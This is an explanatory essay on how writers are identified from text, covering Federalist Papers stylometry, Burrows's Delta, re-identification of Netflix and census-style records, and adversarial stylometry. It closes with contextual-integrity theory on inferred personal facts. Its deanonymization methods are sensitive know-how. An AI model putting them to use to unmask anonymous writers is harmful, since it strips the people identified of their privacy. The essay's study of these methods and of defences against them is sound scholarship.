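# How language models identify authors and infer personal facts from text

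## 1964 to 2012: how writing gave its author away before language models

Authorship attribution means naming the person who wrote a text. People have tried it on contested wills, threatening letters and unsigned literary works. Since the 1960s they have often relied on stylometry, which compares authors by measuring features of their writing style, such as how often they use common words. A related field, deanonymization, links an anonymous or pseudonymous text, account or record to a real person or to another account. A pseudonymous account has a lasting username that does not reveal its owner's legal identity. Language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce more of it, can now do both. Most of the underlying ideas are decades older than the models, and some date from when statisticians counted words on slips of paper.

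An invented, unsigned post on a forum for nurses reads: "Third night shift running, and the 11 tram stopped short of the hospital again because of the marathon. Whilst I love the ward, I'm done with nights." A stranger might learn the writer's city from it, since few cities have a number 11 tram that serves a hospital and also held a marathon that day. Working out a personal fact that a text does not state, such as the city here, is called attribute inference. The stranger might also find a user on another site complaining about the same ward, which links the post to that account without revealing who owns it. Or the stranger might learn the writer's name. These are separate results, though they are easily confused as "losing one's anonymity". Someone can be certain of the city without knowing which of its several thousand nurses wrote the post.

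The tram, the marathon and the ward are content clues. The clipped opening and the use of "whilst" where most people write "while" are style clues. Anyone can check a content clue like the tram against a timetable, but a style clue is useless without other writing by the same person to compare it with. Style clues are harder to hide, because a cautious writer can leave out the tram but hardly anyone knows how often they write "whilst". Some writers do try to disguise such habits.

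### Measuring an identification method

Suppose someone gives a program 100 unsigned posts, each by a different person, and a list of 1,000 forum members. That list is the candidate pool, the set of people or accounts the method searches. Eighty of the 100 writers are on the list. The program names a writer for 40 posts, gets 30 of those right, and abstains on the other 60. Its precision, the share of guesses that are right, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of identifiable people it correctly identifies, is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If it had to answer every time, it might get 44 out of 100 right. Recall would then rise to 55% and precision would fall to 44%, so a figure for one means very little without the other.

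The number of candidates matters too. Random guessing picks the right person from two candidates about half the time, as Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, while picking the right user out of 10,000 takes a far stronger method. Precision also depends on how likely the right person is to be among the candidates.

All of this describes closed-world identification, in which the author is picked from a given list of candidates. Open-world identification is harder because there is no list and the author could be anybody. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested recent language models in the open world in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. The classic stylometric studies all started from a list, and the most famous of them had two candidates.

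### Hamilton or Madison

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 newspaper essays under the pen name Publius, urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians broadly agreed that Jay wrote five of these Federalist Papers, Hamilton 43 and Madison 14, and that three were joint work. The other 12 were in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. Hamilton's claims were not printed until after his death, and Madison waited another decade to make his own.

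Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, the journal summary of a book that followed in 1964, treated the dispute as a test case for statistics. The case was hard because both men wrote in the same ornate style, and the average sentence in their undisputed papers ran to 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Words with a lot of meaning were also poor evidence, because how often a writer uses "war", for example, depends mostly on whether the essay is about war. Mosteller and Wallace therefore concentrated on function words, filler words such as "by", "to" and "of", whose rates stay fairly stable when the topic changes. The best single word they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000.

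To turn such rates into evidence, they needed a formula for how counts vary by chance. The simplest one they used was the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events. If a writer uses a word λ times on average in a text of a given length, the chance of exactly x uses is e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!. For x = 0, this is e^(−λ).

Now take a text of 2,000 words that does not contain "upon" at all.

- If Hamilton wrote it, λ is 2 × 3 = 6, and the chance of no "upon" is e^(−6), or about 0.00248.
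- If Madison wrote it, λ is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, and the chance is e^(−1/3), or about 0.717.

Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 289 to 1 in favour of Madison. By Bayes' theorem, the final odds equal the initial odds times the likelihood ratio. A reader who began at even odds would therefore end at about 289 to 1 for Madison, while a historian who began at 100 to 1 for Hamilton would end at nearly 3 to 1 for Madison.

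Many weak clues can together settle a question that no single clue can, because the odds from each word can be multiplied if the words' counts are roughly independent. In an example that Mosteller and Wallace worked with simplified rates, four uses of "also" in 2,000 words favour Madison by about 10 to 1. Multiplying by the odds from the missing "upon" gives about 2,800 to 1.

Real writers are less regular than the Poisson formula assumes. A writer's rate for a word varies from one essay to the next, so a surprising count is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this with a second formula, the negative binomial, which spreads the counts more widely. If we apply their estimate of the spread in Hamilton's "upon" to the example above, and assume that the rate stays constant within an essay, the 289 falls to roughly 30. They found that the choice of formula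 greatly affected their results, much more than the choice of starting assumptions about each author's rates, which critics of Bayesian methods had expected to be the problem.

For the main analysis they narrowed 165 candidate words to 30. Using the negative binomial, the method assigned all 98 texts of known authorship to the right man, but the same texts had supplied the word rates, which makes this a weaker test than one on new texts. They also ran a simpler analysis that better shows the risk of testing a method on the texts used to build it. They picked and weighted words on about half of the known texts and then tried them on the rest. The gap between the two authors shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5, which was still wide enough to separate every known text.

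Mosteller and Wallace attributed all 12 disputed papers to Madison. After corrections, the odds in his favor were lowest for No. 55, at 80 to 1, and next lowest for No. 56, at 800 to 1. The raw odds for the others were far higher, but Mosteller and Wallace did not take them at face value. Their model did not account for a blunder in the arithmetic or for one man heavily rewriting the other's draft, and they thought even thousands to one might be a bit extreme once they allowed for such events.

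Mosteller and Wallace were also surprised that the most ordinary words were the most useful for identifying the author. "Upon" was the best single clue, but a group of eight very common words, including "to", "of", "by" and "there", was stronger. Cook (2025), in *Analyzing the Federalist Papers*, recounts that the two men had no electronic text and cut a printed copy into single words to count them, though their acknowledgements also thank several people for programming word counts.

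The consensus is now that Madison wrote the disputed papers, though some disagree. *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* later argued that many or all of the 12 were collaborations. Mosteller and Wallace had considered one version of that idea, in which Madison revised Hamilton's drafts, and judged it unlikely because the revisions would have had to be enormous. However, their calculation compared the two men only as sole authors, so it could not identify a paper as joint work.

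### From two candidates to many

Mosteller and Wallace remarked that picking one writer from among many left plenty of room for new ideas. John Burrows, a leading figure in the computer analysis of literary texts, supplied a popular one in 2002. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, describes Burrows's Delta as an average difference in z-scores over a set of high-frequency words. A z-score is a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. The procedure runs as follows:

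1. Choose the most frequent words in a collection of texts by the candidate authors.
2. Work out how often each candidate, and the unsigned text, uses each word per 1,000 words.
3. For each word, find the average rate across the collection and the standard deviation.
4. Turn every rate into a z-score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
5. For each candidate, take the gap between the candidate's z-score and the unsigned text's z-score on every word, ignore the sign, and average the gaps. That average is Delta, and the candidate with the smallest Delta is the best guess.

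Here is a toy case with three words and made-up rates. The z-scores are in brackets.

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Unsigned text | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 68 (+1.0) | 64 (+0.5) | 56 (−0.5) |
| of | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 27.5 (−0.5) | 35 (+1.0) |
| and | 30 | 6 | 33 (+0.5) | 30 (0) | 36 (+1.0) |

Candidate A differs from the unsigned text by 0.5 on every word, so A's Delta is 0.5. Candidate B differs by 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5, which averages 1.33, so A is the better guess. Without step 4, the raw differences for "the" would outweigh those for every other word because "the" is so common.

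Delta requires no theory of how word counts vary, and adding a fiftieth candidate is no harder than adding a third. It ranks the candidates but doesn't estimate how likely each one is to be the author. Some candidate always has the smallest Delta, even when the real author is not in the pool, so a user who wants the option of naming no one has to add a rule for it.

### Identifying people without their prose

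Meanwhile, tables of data with no prose in them showed that content clues were stronger than most people assumed. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that 87% of the US population, 216 million of 248 million people, were probably unique in their combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth. American states were collecting hospital records and often passing them on with the names removed but those three facts left in. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It included the same three facts with each voter's name and address, so anyone with both files could match voters to hospital records.

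This works for Cambridge because two sexes, five postcodes and a century of birth dates give 365,000 possible combinations, and the list had only 54,805 voters. Most combinations therefore match nobody, and one that matches a voter usually matches only one. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, a page from the project Sweeney leads, her earliest example was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

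The 87% figure, one of the best known in privacy research, is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, recalculated it as 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle could not explain the difference from 87% for certain, but suspected the 1990 data, which gave ages by postcode only in five-year bands. By any of these figures, three ordinary facts are enough to single out most Americans. Golle also found that replacing the full date of birth with the year alone reduces the share to 0.2%, which suggests that publishing the facts in less precise form is an easy remedy.

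That remedy fails once each record contains enough detail. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber's viewing to find that person's record.

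Their method scores every record on how well it fits what the outsider knows, and later work kept returning to two of its features. The first is rarity weighting. A match on a film counts in proportion to 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it), so agreeing on a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as agreeing on one with 100,000. The second is a test of whether the best score stands out. The program divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, and reports no match if the result is below 1.5. If the standard deviation is 1, for instance, the program reports no match when the top two scores are 9 and 8.5, but makes an identification when they are 9 and 6. This test mattered because Netflix had released less than an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the target's might not be among them. When Narayanan and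 Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the search again, the program usually reported no match.

In simulations that drew the outsider's knowledge from the records themselves, eight ratings singled out 99% of records, even when two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days singled out 68%, and an outsider could learn that much by talking with a colleague about films.

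Narayanan and Shmatikov then ran a more realistic trial using IMDb, a public film site where people often post ratings under their real names. The site's terms limited them to a few dozen users. Two of those users matched Netflix records, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations between the best and second-best candidates. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very hard to attribute to chance. Narayanan and Shmatikov presented the result as a proof of concept that implied nothing about how many IMDb users could be identified. Linking the accounts also allowed attribute inference. One of the two users had rated political documentaries and religious films on Netflix, and Narayanan and Shmatikov used those ratings to make guesses about the person's politics and faith that the public IMDb page did not support.

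In their 2019 retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov explain the principle in terms of bits. A fact provides one bit of information if it halves the number of people a record could describe, and 33 bits are enough to identify one person among everyone alive. It doesn't matter whether those bits come from a birth date or a taste for obscure films. Blurring a few facts protects anonymity when a record contains only a few, but fails when it contains hundreds.

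### A hundred thousand blogs

Writing style also provides bits of identifying information. A preference for "since" over "because" typically provides less than one bit, but a long text contains many such preferences. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested whether these preferences together could identify one blogger among 100,000. Earlier work based purely on style had covered up to about 300 authors.

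Narayanan described the experiment in a blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). The team removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program rank all the blogs by how likely each was to be their source. The program reduced every post to about 1,200 numbers, such as how often function words appear, the share of words in capitals, the number of words that occur only once, and measures of sentence grammar. The team left out words that would reveal the topic.

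The top guess was right about 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for a random guess. The right blog was among the top 20 guesses in 35% of cases. Accuracy rose to between 30% and 35% for authors with 40 to 50 known posts, compared with the average of 20.

Letting the program abstain had the largest effect. When it answered only if it was confident, precision rose from 20% to over 80%, while recall halved to about 10%. Across the whole pool of 100,000 bloggers, that would mean roughly 12,500 attempts, of which 10,000 would be correct and 2,500 wrong, and no answer for the other 87,500.

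Three posts from a blog naturally resemble the rest of that blog in tone and purpose, so the team also ran a harder test on about 2,000 pairs of different blogs by the same person, found through public Google profiles that listed more than one. This test is closer to the risk faced by a real anonymous writer, such as someone who runs a cooking blog under their own name and writes about politics anonymously. Given one blog of a pair, the program picked out the other about 12% of the time. Letting it abstain when it wasn't confident raised precision to over 50% but again halved recall.

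Narayanan's post called the threat "already real", but the attack it described still relied on a human investigator. The program would produce a shortlist, and the investigator would check it against clues the program ignored, such as topic and location, or police might obtain login times from the blog host. The attack also required signed writing by the right author, collected beforehand. The Netflix method did not need writing samples, but it needed ratings and dates already arranged in columns, and most of what people post online is not arranged that way.

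Lermen and colleagues argue that ordinary pseudonymous accounts were rarely identified in these years because an attack needed either structured data or many hours from a skilled investigator, and investigators saved their time for valuable targets. Identification was possible in principle, but the effort it took protected nearly everyone. Legal writers call this protection practical obscurity. The nurse's post had only two sentences for stylometry to analyze and no structured data to match against other records, so finding its author in 2012 would have required a person with a reason to look up the tram.

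## 2000 to 2022: disguising a writing style

A writer can try to change the habits that stylometry measures, so that it fails to identify who wrote a text or identifies the wrong person. Researchers call this adversarial stylometry. Between 2000 and 2022, they tested both people who disguised their own prose and programs that did it for them.

In *Can Pseudonymity Really Guarantee Privacy?*, IBM researchers Rao and Rohatgi (2000) warned that privacy software hid the address a message came from but left its wording almost untouched. They took five years of posts from a public newsgroup on cryptography and divided each prolific member's posts into an earlier and a later set, as if two accounts had written them. Their program then used the rates of function words to find accounts that were each other's closest match. With more than 10,000 words per account, it correctly matched 34 of the 42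 pairs and made one false match. It did nearly as well with about 6,500 words per account.

They were less successful at matching newsgroup posts to formal technical documents by the same people, and suspected that the difference in formality was the reason. Switching to another kind of writing had apparently made people harder to identify even when they weren't trying to disguise their style, which matters for judging the later experiments.

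Rao and Rohatgi thought some identifying habits would be easy to hide. For example, one member could be recognized by the spelling "naiive", which a spellchecker would correct. To disguise a writer's use of function words, they half-jokingly suggested translating a message into another language and back, though they expected the translation software of 2000 to garble it.

Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006), in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, estimated how much editing it would take to disguise a writing style. They used the disputed Federalist Papers and supposed that Madison wanted to hide his part in them. Their program ranked words by how well each one separated Madison from Hamilton, and set a target rate for each. For No. 49, which has 3,849 words, this meant 42 changes, including six more uses of "upon" and nine fewer of "on". The edits averaged about 14 changes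 per 1,000 words across the 12 papers, after which every classifier they tried attributed all 12 to Hamilton.

But Kacmarcik and Gamon changed only the word counts and never rewrote a paper. Someone removing "on" nine times from the text would have to reword sentences, which would change the counts of other words.

A more thorough attack, called unmasking, still detected Madison. It trains a classifier to tell two sets of texts apart, deletes the words the classifier relies on most, and repeats. Accuracy falls quickly if one person wrote both sets, because only a few superficial differences separate them, and slowly if two people did, because their styles differ in many ways. When Kacmarcik and Gamon compared the altered papers with Madison's known work, accuracy still fell quickly. Adjusting 35 words instead of 14 made the drop less pronounced but required about 25 changes per 1,000 words.

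### People disguising their own prose

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, tested passages that people had actually written to defeat stylometry. They began with 12 volunteers, mostly from classes and personal contacts at Drexel University, and then recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The 45 each supplied at least 6,500 words of formal writing they had already done, such as essays and work reports. They then wrote two new passages of about 500 words:

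- For obfuscation, they described their neighbourhood while hiding their own style. They received no advice on how to do it.
- For imitation, they described their day in the third person in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*.

The whole task took about an hour. The team also tried machine translation, which required no work from the writer. They used Google Translate and Bing Translator to translate unmodified passages from the 12 volunteers into German, Japanese, or both in turn, and then back into English.

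They attacked the results with three classifiers. One was a small neural network that used nine simple measures, such as average sentence length and syllables per word. Another compared vocabulary and gave a shared word more weight if it had many synonyms, because someone who writes "verdant" chose it over several alternatives. The strongest was a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between one author's texts and another's. It used 557 features, 403 of them function words.

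Accuracy on ordinary writing exceeded 95% in the easiest cases. On the obfuscated passages it fell to about the level of random guessing, and only the support vector machine stayed somewhat above that. Imitation hid the writers about as well as obfuscation did. When the team added McCarthy to the candidates, up to 67% of imitations were attributed to him, depending on the classifier. The support vector machine was generally about half as likely as the others to attribute an imitation to him.

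Translation was the least effective disguise. The vocabulary method identified who wrote 84.5% of the original passages and 84.8% of those translated into Japanese and back with Google Translate. Translating through both languages reduced this to 75%. The other two classifiers used the simple measures in this test, and their accuracy fell from about 65% to between 44% and 59% after a single round trip.

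Part of the reason is that simple sentences came back nearly unchanged. McCarthy's "They passed through the city at noon of the day following" returned from German as "They crossed the city at noon the following day". Complicated sentences did change, but often into nonsense. After translation through German and Japanese, a line about how the things you put into your head stay there forever began "You are dead, that there always is set". Translation also tends to keep a passage's content words, which probably explains why the vocabulary method held up so well.

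However, the comparison favored manual disguise over translation. The translated passages came from the volunteers' existing work, while the people disguising their style by hand wrote about a new subject. The team measured normal accuracy on passages from the same collections of essays and reports used to train the classifiers, where topics often overlapped. Some of the drop in accuracy for the manual disguises therefore came from the change of subject.

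Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, measured how much this mattered. They had 65 new participants all describe their neighbourhoods, and assigned them at random to obfuscate, imitate McCarthy or write normally. They then translated the normal essays. With ten candidates, the support vector machine produced these results:

| Disguise | Authors correctly identified |
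|---|---|
| None | 36.6% |
| Obfuscation | 14.0% |
| Imitation | 21.5% |
| Translation through Japanese | 23.6% |
| Translation through German | 26.5% |
| Translation through German, then Japanese | 28.9% |
| Random guessing, for comparison | 10.0% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where the classifier was only 36.6% accurate with ten candidates, although none of them was trying to disguise their writing. On the 2012 data, the same kind of classifier had correctly attributed about 82% of ordinary passages with 40 candidates. Obfuscation still gave further protection, cutting accuracy with 20 candidates from 30.2% to 4.3%, slightly below chance.

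Translation through Japanese now did nearly as well as imitation. The fairer baseline may explain some of this improvement, but Google had also switched to neural translation, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. The translations mostly kept their meaning, though translation through German left the misspelling "optomistic" unchanged. Wang and colleagues also warn that a whistleblower who pastes a text into an online translator takes a new risk, because an employer or government may be monitoring the traffic.

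### Advice from Anonymouth

The Drexel group also built Anonymouth, a program to help writers disguise their style, and introduced it in *Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"* (2012). The title is an example of the kind of advice the program gave.

*Anonymouth Revamped* (2013) describes the procedure. The user loads the text to disguise, some of their other writing, and writing by at least three other people. The program measures the features of these texts and tests how easily a classifier can tell who wrote the first. It then groups the feature values into several possible sets of targets, tries each set on the classifier, and chooses the one that hides the author best. The user edits towards those targets and runs the test again, repeating this until satisfied.

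The first version listed features, including short sequences of letters, and told the user to include more or fewer of each. *Anonymouth Revamped* describes the resulting program as "completely unusable". The instructions were hard to follow because people don't normally compose sentences by counting letters. A 500-word text, for example, contains roughly 160 uses of the letter "i". To remove 16 of them, a writer has to find other ways to say "in", "is", "it" or "which", and every replacement changes the counts of other letters and words.

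The revised program suggested different ways to express an idea and things to add or remove. Brennan and colleagues recognized that even good suggestions might hide the writer only from the classifier that produced them. Anonymouth is no longer maintained, and Wang and colleagues say it is virtually unusable on current operating systems. They found no maintained alternative for people without technical skills.

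### Leaving the rewriting to a program

From 2016 to 2018, the PAN text-analysis competitions challenged teams to rewrite texts automatically so that software could no longer match them to their authors. *The Case for Being Average* (2017) cites some of the 2016 methods, including one that used translation and another that replaced words using a language model and WordNet, a database of synonyms. The paper itself proposed shifting a text's style towards the average. Synonym replacement is easy but clumsy. For example, a program that does not understand the phrase "third night shift running" might replace "running" with "jogging".

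A synonym rule also doesn't test whether a change helps hide the author. Mutant-X, from 2019, made many copies of a text with different random substitutions and tested each on an authorship classifier. It kept the copies that made the classifier less confident about the real author while staying close to the original meaning, then altered those and repeated the process. Like Anonymouth, it aimed to fool a particular classifier, so its changes might not fool another that relies on different writing habits.

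Neural style transfer rewrote whole sentences. One network converted a sentence into a list of numbers, and another turned those numbers into a sentence in a different style. *A4NT* (2017) used this approach to hide an author's personal attributes, such as gender, by training the rewriter against another network trained to detect them.

*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a review of such work, compares two other neural methods that rewrote text to sound like the other gender. They reduced a gender classifier's accuracy from 82% to 40% and 43%. If there are only two possible answers, an attacker who suspected the rewriting could reverse every guess, turning 40% accuracy into 60%. The rewritten sentences also read poorly, with human judges giving them average fluency scores of 2.42 and 2.81 out of 4.

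Keeping the meaning was even harder. One team had some success by training on different English translations of the Bible, which give the same verse in several styles. Wang and colleagues report that the team's output fooled a strong classifier and preserved the content. Most writing has no parallel versions to train on. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, tested three leading neural methods and found that none reliably kept the meaning. The methods preserved it only when they reproduced the original text exactly, which left the style unchanged.

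### Attackers who expect a disguise

Most of these tests assumed that the attacker had not considered the possibility of disguise, but an attacker can look for signs of it. People in the 2012 experiment tended to disguise their writing in the same way, with shorter sentences and simpler words, and a classifier can learn that pattern. According to *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022), Afroz and colleagues, in a separate 2012 study, and the computational linguist Patrick Juola both found that attempts to hide or deceive could be detected.

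Detecting a disguise does not identify the writer, but it gives an investigator reason to distrust the classifier's answer. This can protect an innocent person whom an imitator is trying to frame. However, a disguise also suggests that the writer expected to be a suspect, which is useful to an employer hunting for a leak.

A disguise is also harder to maintain over time. Afroz and colleagues studied "Gay Girl in Damascus", a blog by an American posing as a Syrian woman. Other evidence had already exposed the hoax, but Brennan and colleagues report that stylometry also showed a strong correlation between the blog and the American's own writing.

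Attackers who know which program disguised a text can also run every candidate's known writing through that program and retrain their classifiers on the output. Gröndahl and Asokan found that attackers could overcome style transfer in this way, but that choosing at random among possible paraphrases made the attack harder. A program that always makes the same substitutions leaves a predictable trace of the writer's original habits, which random choices obscure.

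Finding out which program a writer used may not be difficult. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could guess the translation software and the intermediate language from the translated text. They don't see this as an immediate threat to the author, but an attacker would need this information for retraining. *Protecting Anonymous Speech* (2021) notes that researchers in one of those studies still identified authors with high accuracy after translation.

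### A guarantee against any attacker

Differential privacy offered a way out of this contest, because its protection does not depend on the attacker's method. The idea comes from research on databases. Applied to text, it requires a program that rewrites at random to satisfy the following condition for any two originals x and x′ and any rewritten text y:

P(y given x) ≤ e^ε × P(y given x′)

The number ε, often called the privacy budget, sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0, every original is equally likely to produce a given rewrite, so the rewrite reveals nothing about which one the author wrote. At ε = 1, no original can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another to produce a given rewrite. Retraining a classifier does not change these limits.

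The same limit destroys the text's meaning when ε is small. Suppose a program with a vocabulary of 10,000 words either keeps each word or swaps it for any other at random. To satisfy the condition for each word, it can keep the word with a probability of at most e^ε / (e^ε + 9,999). At ε = 1 it can keep only about one word in 3,700, so the output is gibberish. At ε = 10 it can keep about 69% of words, but one original word can then be about 22,000 times as likely as another to produce a given output word. The ε values for separate words also add up, so a 27-word post at ε = 10 per word has a total ε of 270.

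Choosing replacements with similar meanings makes the text more readable but does not remove the conflict. At ε = 1, a system can be at most 2.7 times as likely to output "tram" when the writer wrote "tram" as when they wrote "casserole". Practical systems therefore use a larger ε or relax the guarantee for words that differ in meaning.

*Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (Arnold, 2026) compared two kinds of rewriting system across a range of privacy budgets. Both preserved the content but made the style more uniform, with fewer signs of interaction, fewer references to context and simpler sentences. This could help against stylometry. But a rewrite that reliably preserves what the original was about cannot also satisfy a strong privacy guarantee covering every possible original.

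### What a new style leaves behind

Preserving the content also preserves the clues in it. Here is how a careful editor might disguise the nurse's post about the tram:

> I have now worked three nights in a row. Because of the marathon, the number 11 tram again failed to reach the hospital. I am fond of my ward, but I want to stop working nights.

The clipped opening, "whilst" and the contraction are gone, but the tram, the hospital and the marathon remain, so a stranger with a timetable could work out the city as easily as before. Rao and Rohatgi warned in 2000 that leaks through a message's ideas could not be fixed without changing its meaning. The nurse could cut the post to "I'm tired of night shifts", which would be much safer but would no longer explain what went wrong that evening.

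## 2004 to 2019: contextual integrity and the problem of inference

A stranger who works out the nurse's city from the tram reads only what the nurse published and breaks no promise, but many people would feel uneasy if a stranger did this to them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is one attempt to say when such unease is justified. Rule (2019), in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, criticizes her arguments but acknowledges that the theory has attracted extraordinary attention.

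Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, wanted to explain what was wrong with public surveillance, such as street cameras and shopper cards. Older accounts of privacy struggled to do so because the people being watched were in public or had handed over the facts themselves. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society has separate spheres with their own standards of justice, and argued that each sphere also has its own norms about information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that norms of appropriateness cover which facts people may reveal in a setting. For example, patients tell doctors about their physical complaints but not their salaries. Norms of distribution cover where the facts may go next. In Nissenbaum's view, such norms apply everywhere, including on a public street.

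Her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, turned this into a fuller theory, which Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, restates. Privacy does not mean secrecy. It means that personal information flows appropriately, and a flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social context. To compare a flow with those norms, an analyst has to specify five parameters:

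- the subject, the person whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, purchase or a court warrant

The people involved count in their social roles, so the recipient is "a doctor" and not "person A".

Suppose a family doctor sends a patient's cholesterol results to a heart specialist in confidence. Each row below changes one parameter and keeps the other four the same.

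| Parameter | New flow | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient's ex-husband sends the specialist the results | He has no part in the treatment |
| Recipient | The doctor sends the results to the patient's employer | The employer could hold them against the patient |
| Subject | The doctor sends the results of someone the specialist is not treating | The specialist has no reason to see them |
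| Type of information | The doctor sends details of the patient's salary | The treatment does not depend on it |
| Transmission principle | The doctor sells the specialist the results | Patients do not expect doctors to profit from their records |

Four of the five flows contain the same kind of medical fact as the original, so calling medical data "sensitive" would not explain these differences. Real disputes often involve changes to several parameters at once. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many patients would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but would object to the doctor selling them to a marketing company. The sale changes both the recipient and the transmission principle.

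Nissenbaum reports that she and Kirsten Martin found in two large surveys that people's expectations depend on all five parameters. When a description left one out, people interpreted the description in different ways.

### Judging a new practice

An entrenched norm is one that people in a context already expect others to follow. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new practice that breaks such a norm is presumed to violate privacy, but it may still be better than the old one. She compares the two practices in three layers: the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom of speech, and the purposes of the context.

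If an employer receives a patient's cholesterol results, the patient might lose a job, while the employer would gain a healthier workforce. People could argue about those interests indefinitely, and Nissenbaum thinks such debates usually neglect the purposes of medicine. Patients who fear that their employer will find out may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. The same reasoning can justify sharing information against a patient's wishes, for instance when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

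Norms with such definite parts lend themselves to formal rules. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, expressed some of the theory in logic. Their rules can permit or forbid a transmission, and can refer to what happened before it or must happen afterwards. One US health rule, for example, lets a hospital give patients their psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist has approved. In simplified notation:

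send(hospital, patient, patient's psychotherapy notes) → earlier: approve(psychiatrist)

Barth and colleagues found that their logic could express many of the privacy rules in US laws on health records, children's online data and finance. But a rule like the one above applies only when someone sends information.

### A fact that nobody sent

Suppose a patient's cholesterol results never leave the clinic, but the patient uses a fitness app. The app's owner passes the patient's weight and step counts to an insurer, which uses them to predict a heart condition even though nobody sent it a diagnosis.

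Nissenbaum's 2019 article is about cases in which private facts are inferred from other information. In one, the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from their purchases. In another, researchers showed that a person's Facebook friendships could reveal their sexual orientation. She also retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted a murder. A man then tells the guests that he was the first to confess to the priest. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that he confessed to murder, although neither remark reveals this by itself.

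Nissenbaum compares such inferences to a food chain, in which "higher-order" facts such as pregnancy are inferred from "lower-order" ones such as vitamin purchases. Companies, she argues, act as if the norms for lower-order data also cover whatever can be inferred from it, so that a company allowed to hold step counts may also hold anything it can infer from them. The public tends to reason the other way and wants the norms for pregnancy to cover vitamin purchases too.

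She rejects both as general rules. In her view, statistics can show how reliably one fact implies another, but not whether the resulting flow of information is appropriate. Fertilizer and diesel fuel are ordinary farm supplies, but their harmlessness doesn't justify using them to build a bomb. The danger of the product can also justify restricting the ingredients. In 2011 the US government proposed registering people who bought large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertilizer. Nissenbaum sees a parallel in the tighter restrictions placed on US Social Security numbers after criminals used them for identity fraud.

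For the heart condition, this means treating the prediction as a new information flow with its own parameters. If people expect insurers to learn about heart disease only from the applicant, or from medical records with the applicant's consent, then predicting it from step counts is a prima facie violation of that norm, even if the insurer has a right to the step counts. The practice then has to pass the three-layer evaluation.

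This is a good answer to anyone who thinks lawful inputs make an inference acceptable, but it fits the five parameters less well. An inference has no obvious sender, because the patient sent step counts and the insurer produced the diagnosis itself. The insurer changed how it used data it already had, and the theory has no parameter for use. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on the logical version, has urged her to add one. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", mainly because companies can get around limits on the flow of data by buying the firm that holds it. A use parameter would handle inference more naturally, but it would also change the theory.

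Another difficulty is that the insurer's prediction may be wrong. In that case, no fact about the patient's heart has flowed anywhere, yet the patient may still pay a higher premium. Nissenbaum counts such errors as harms and would hold companies accountable for them. That protection comes from the later evaluation and does not depend on any norm about who may know what.

She thinks the most serious problem is that no social norm applies to what she calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks, motion-sensor readings and bare GPS coordinates, because they mean nothing to most people until someone interprets them. She describes a manufacturer of "smart" lighting and heating controls who could not see how privacy was relevant to readings of temperature, light and motion, although those readings can reveal who is in a room. Much of stylometry relies on similar material, such as how often someone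 writes "whilst", and no forum has a norm about that. The tram does mean something to the nurse's readers, but they think of a bad journey to work rather than an address.

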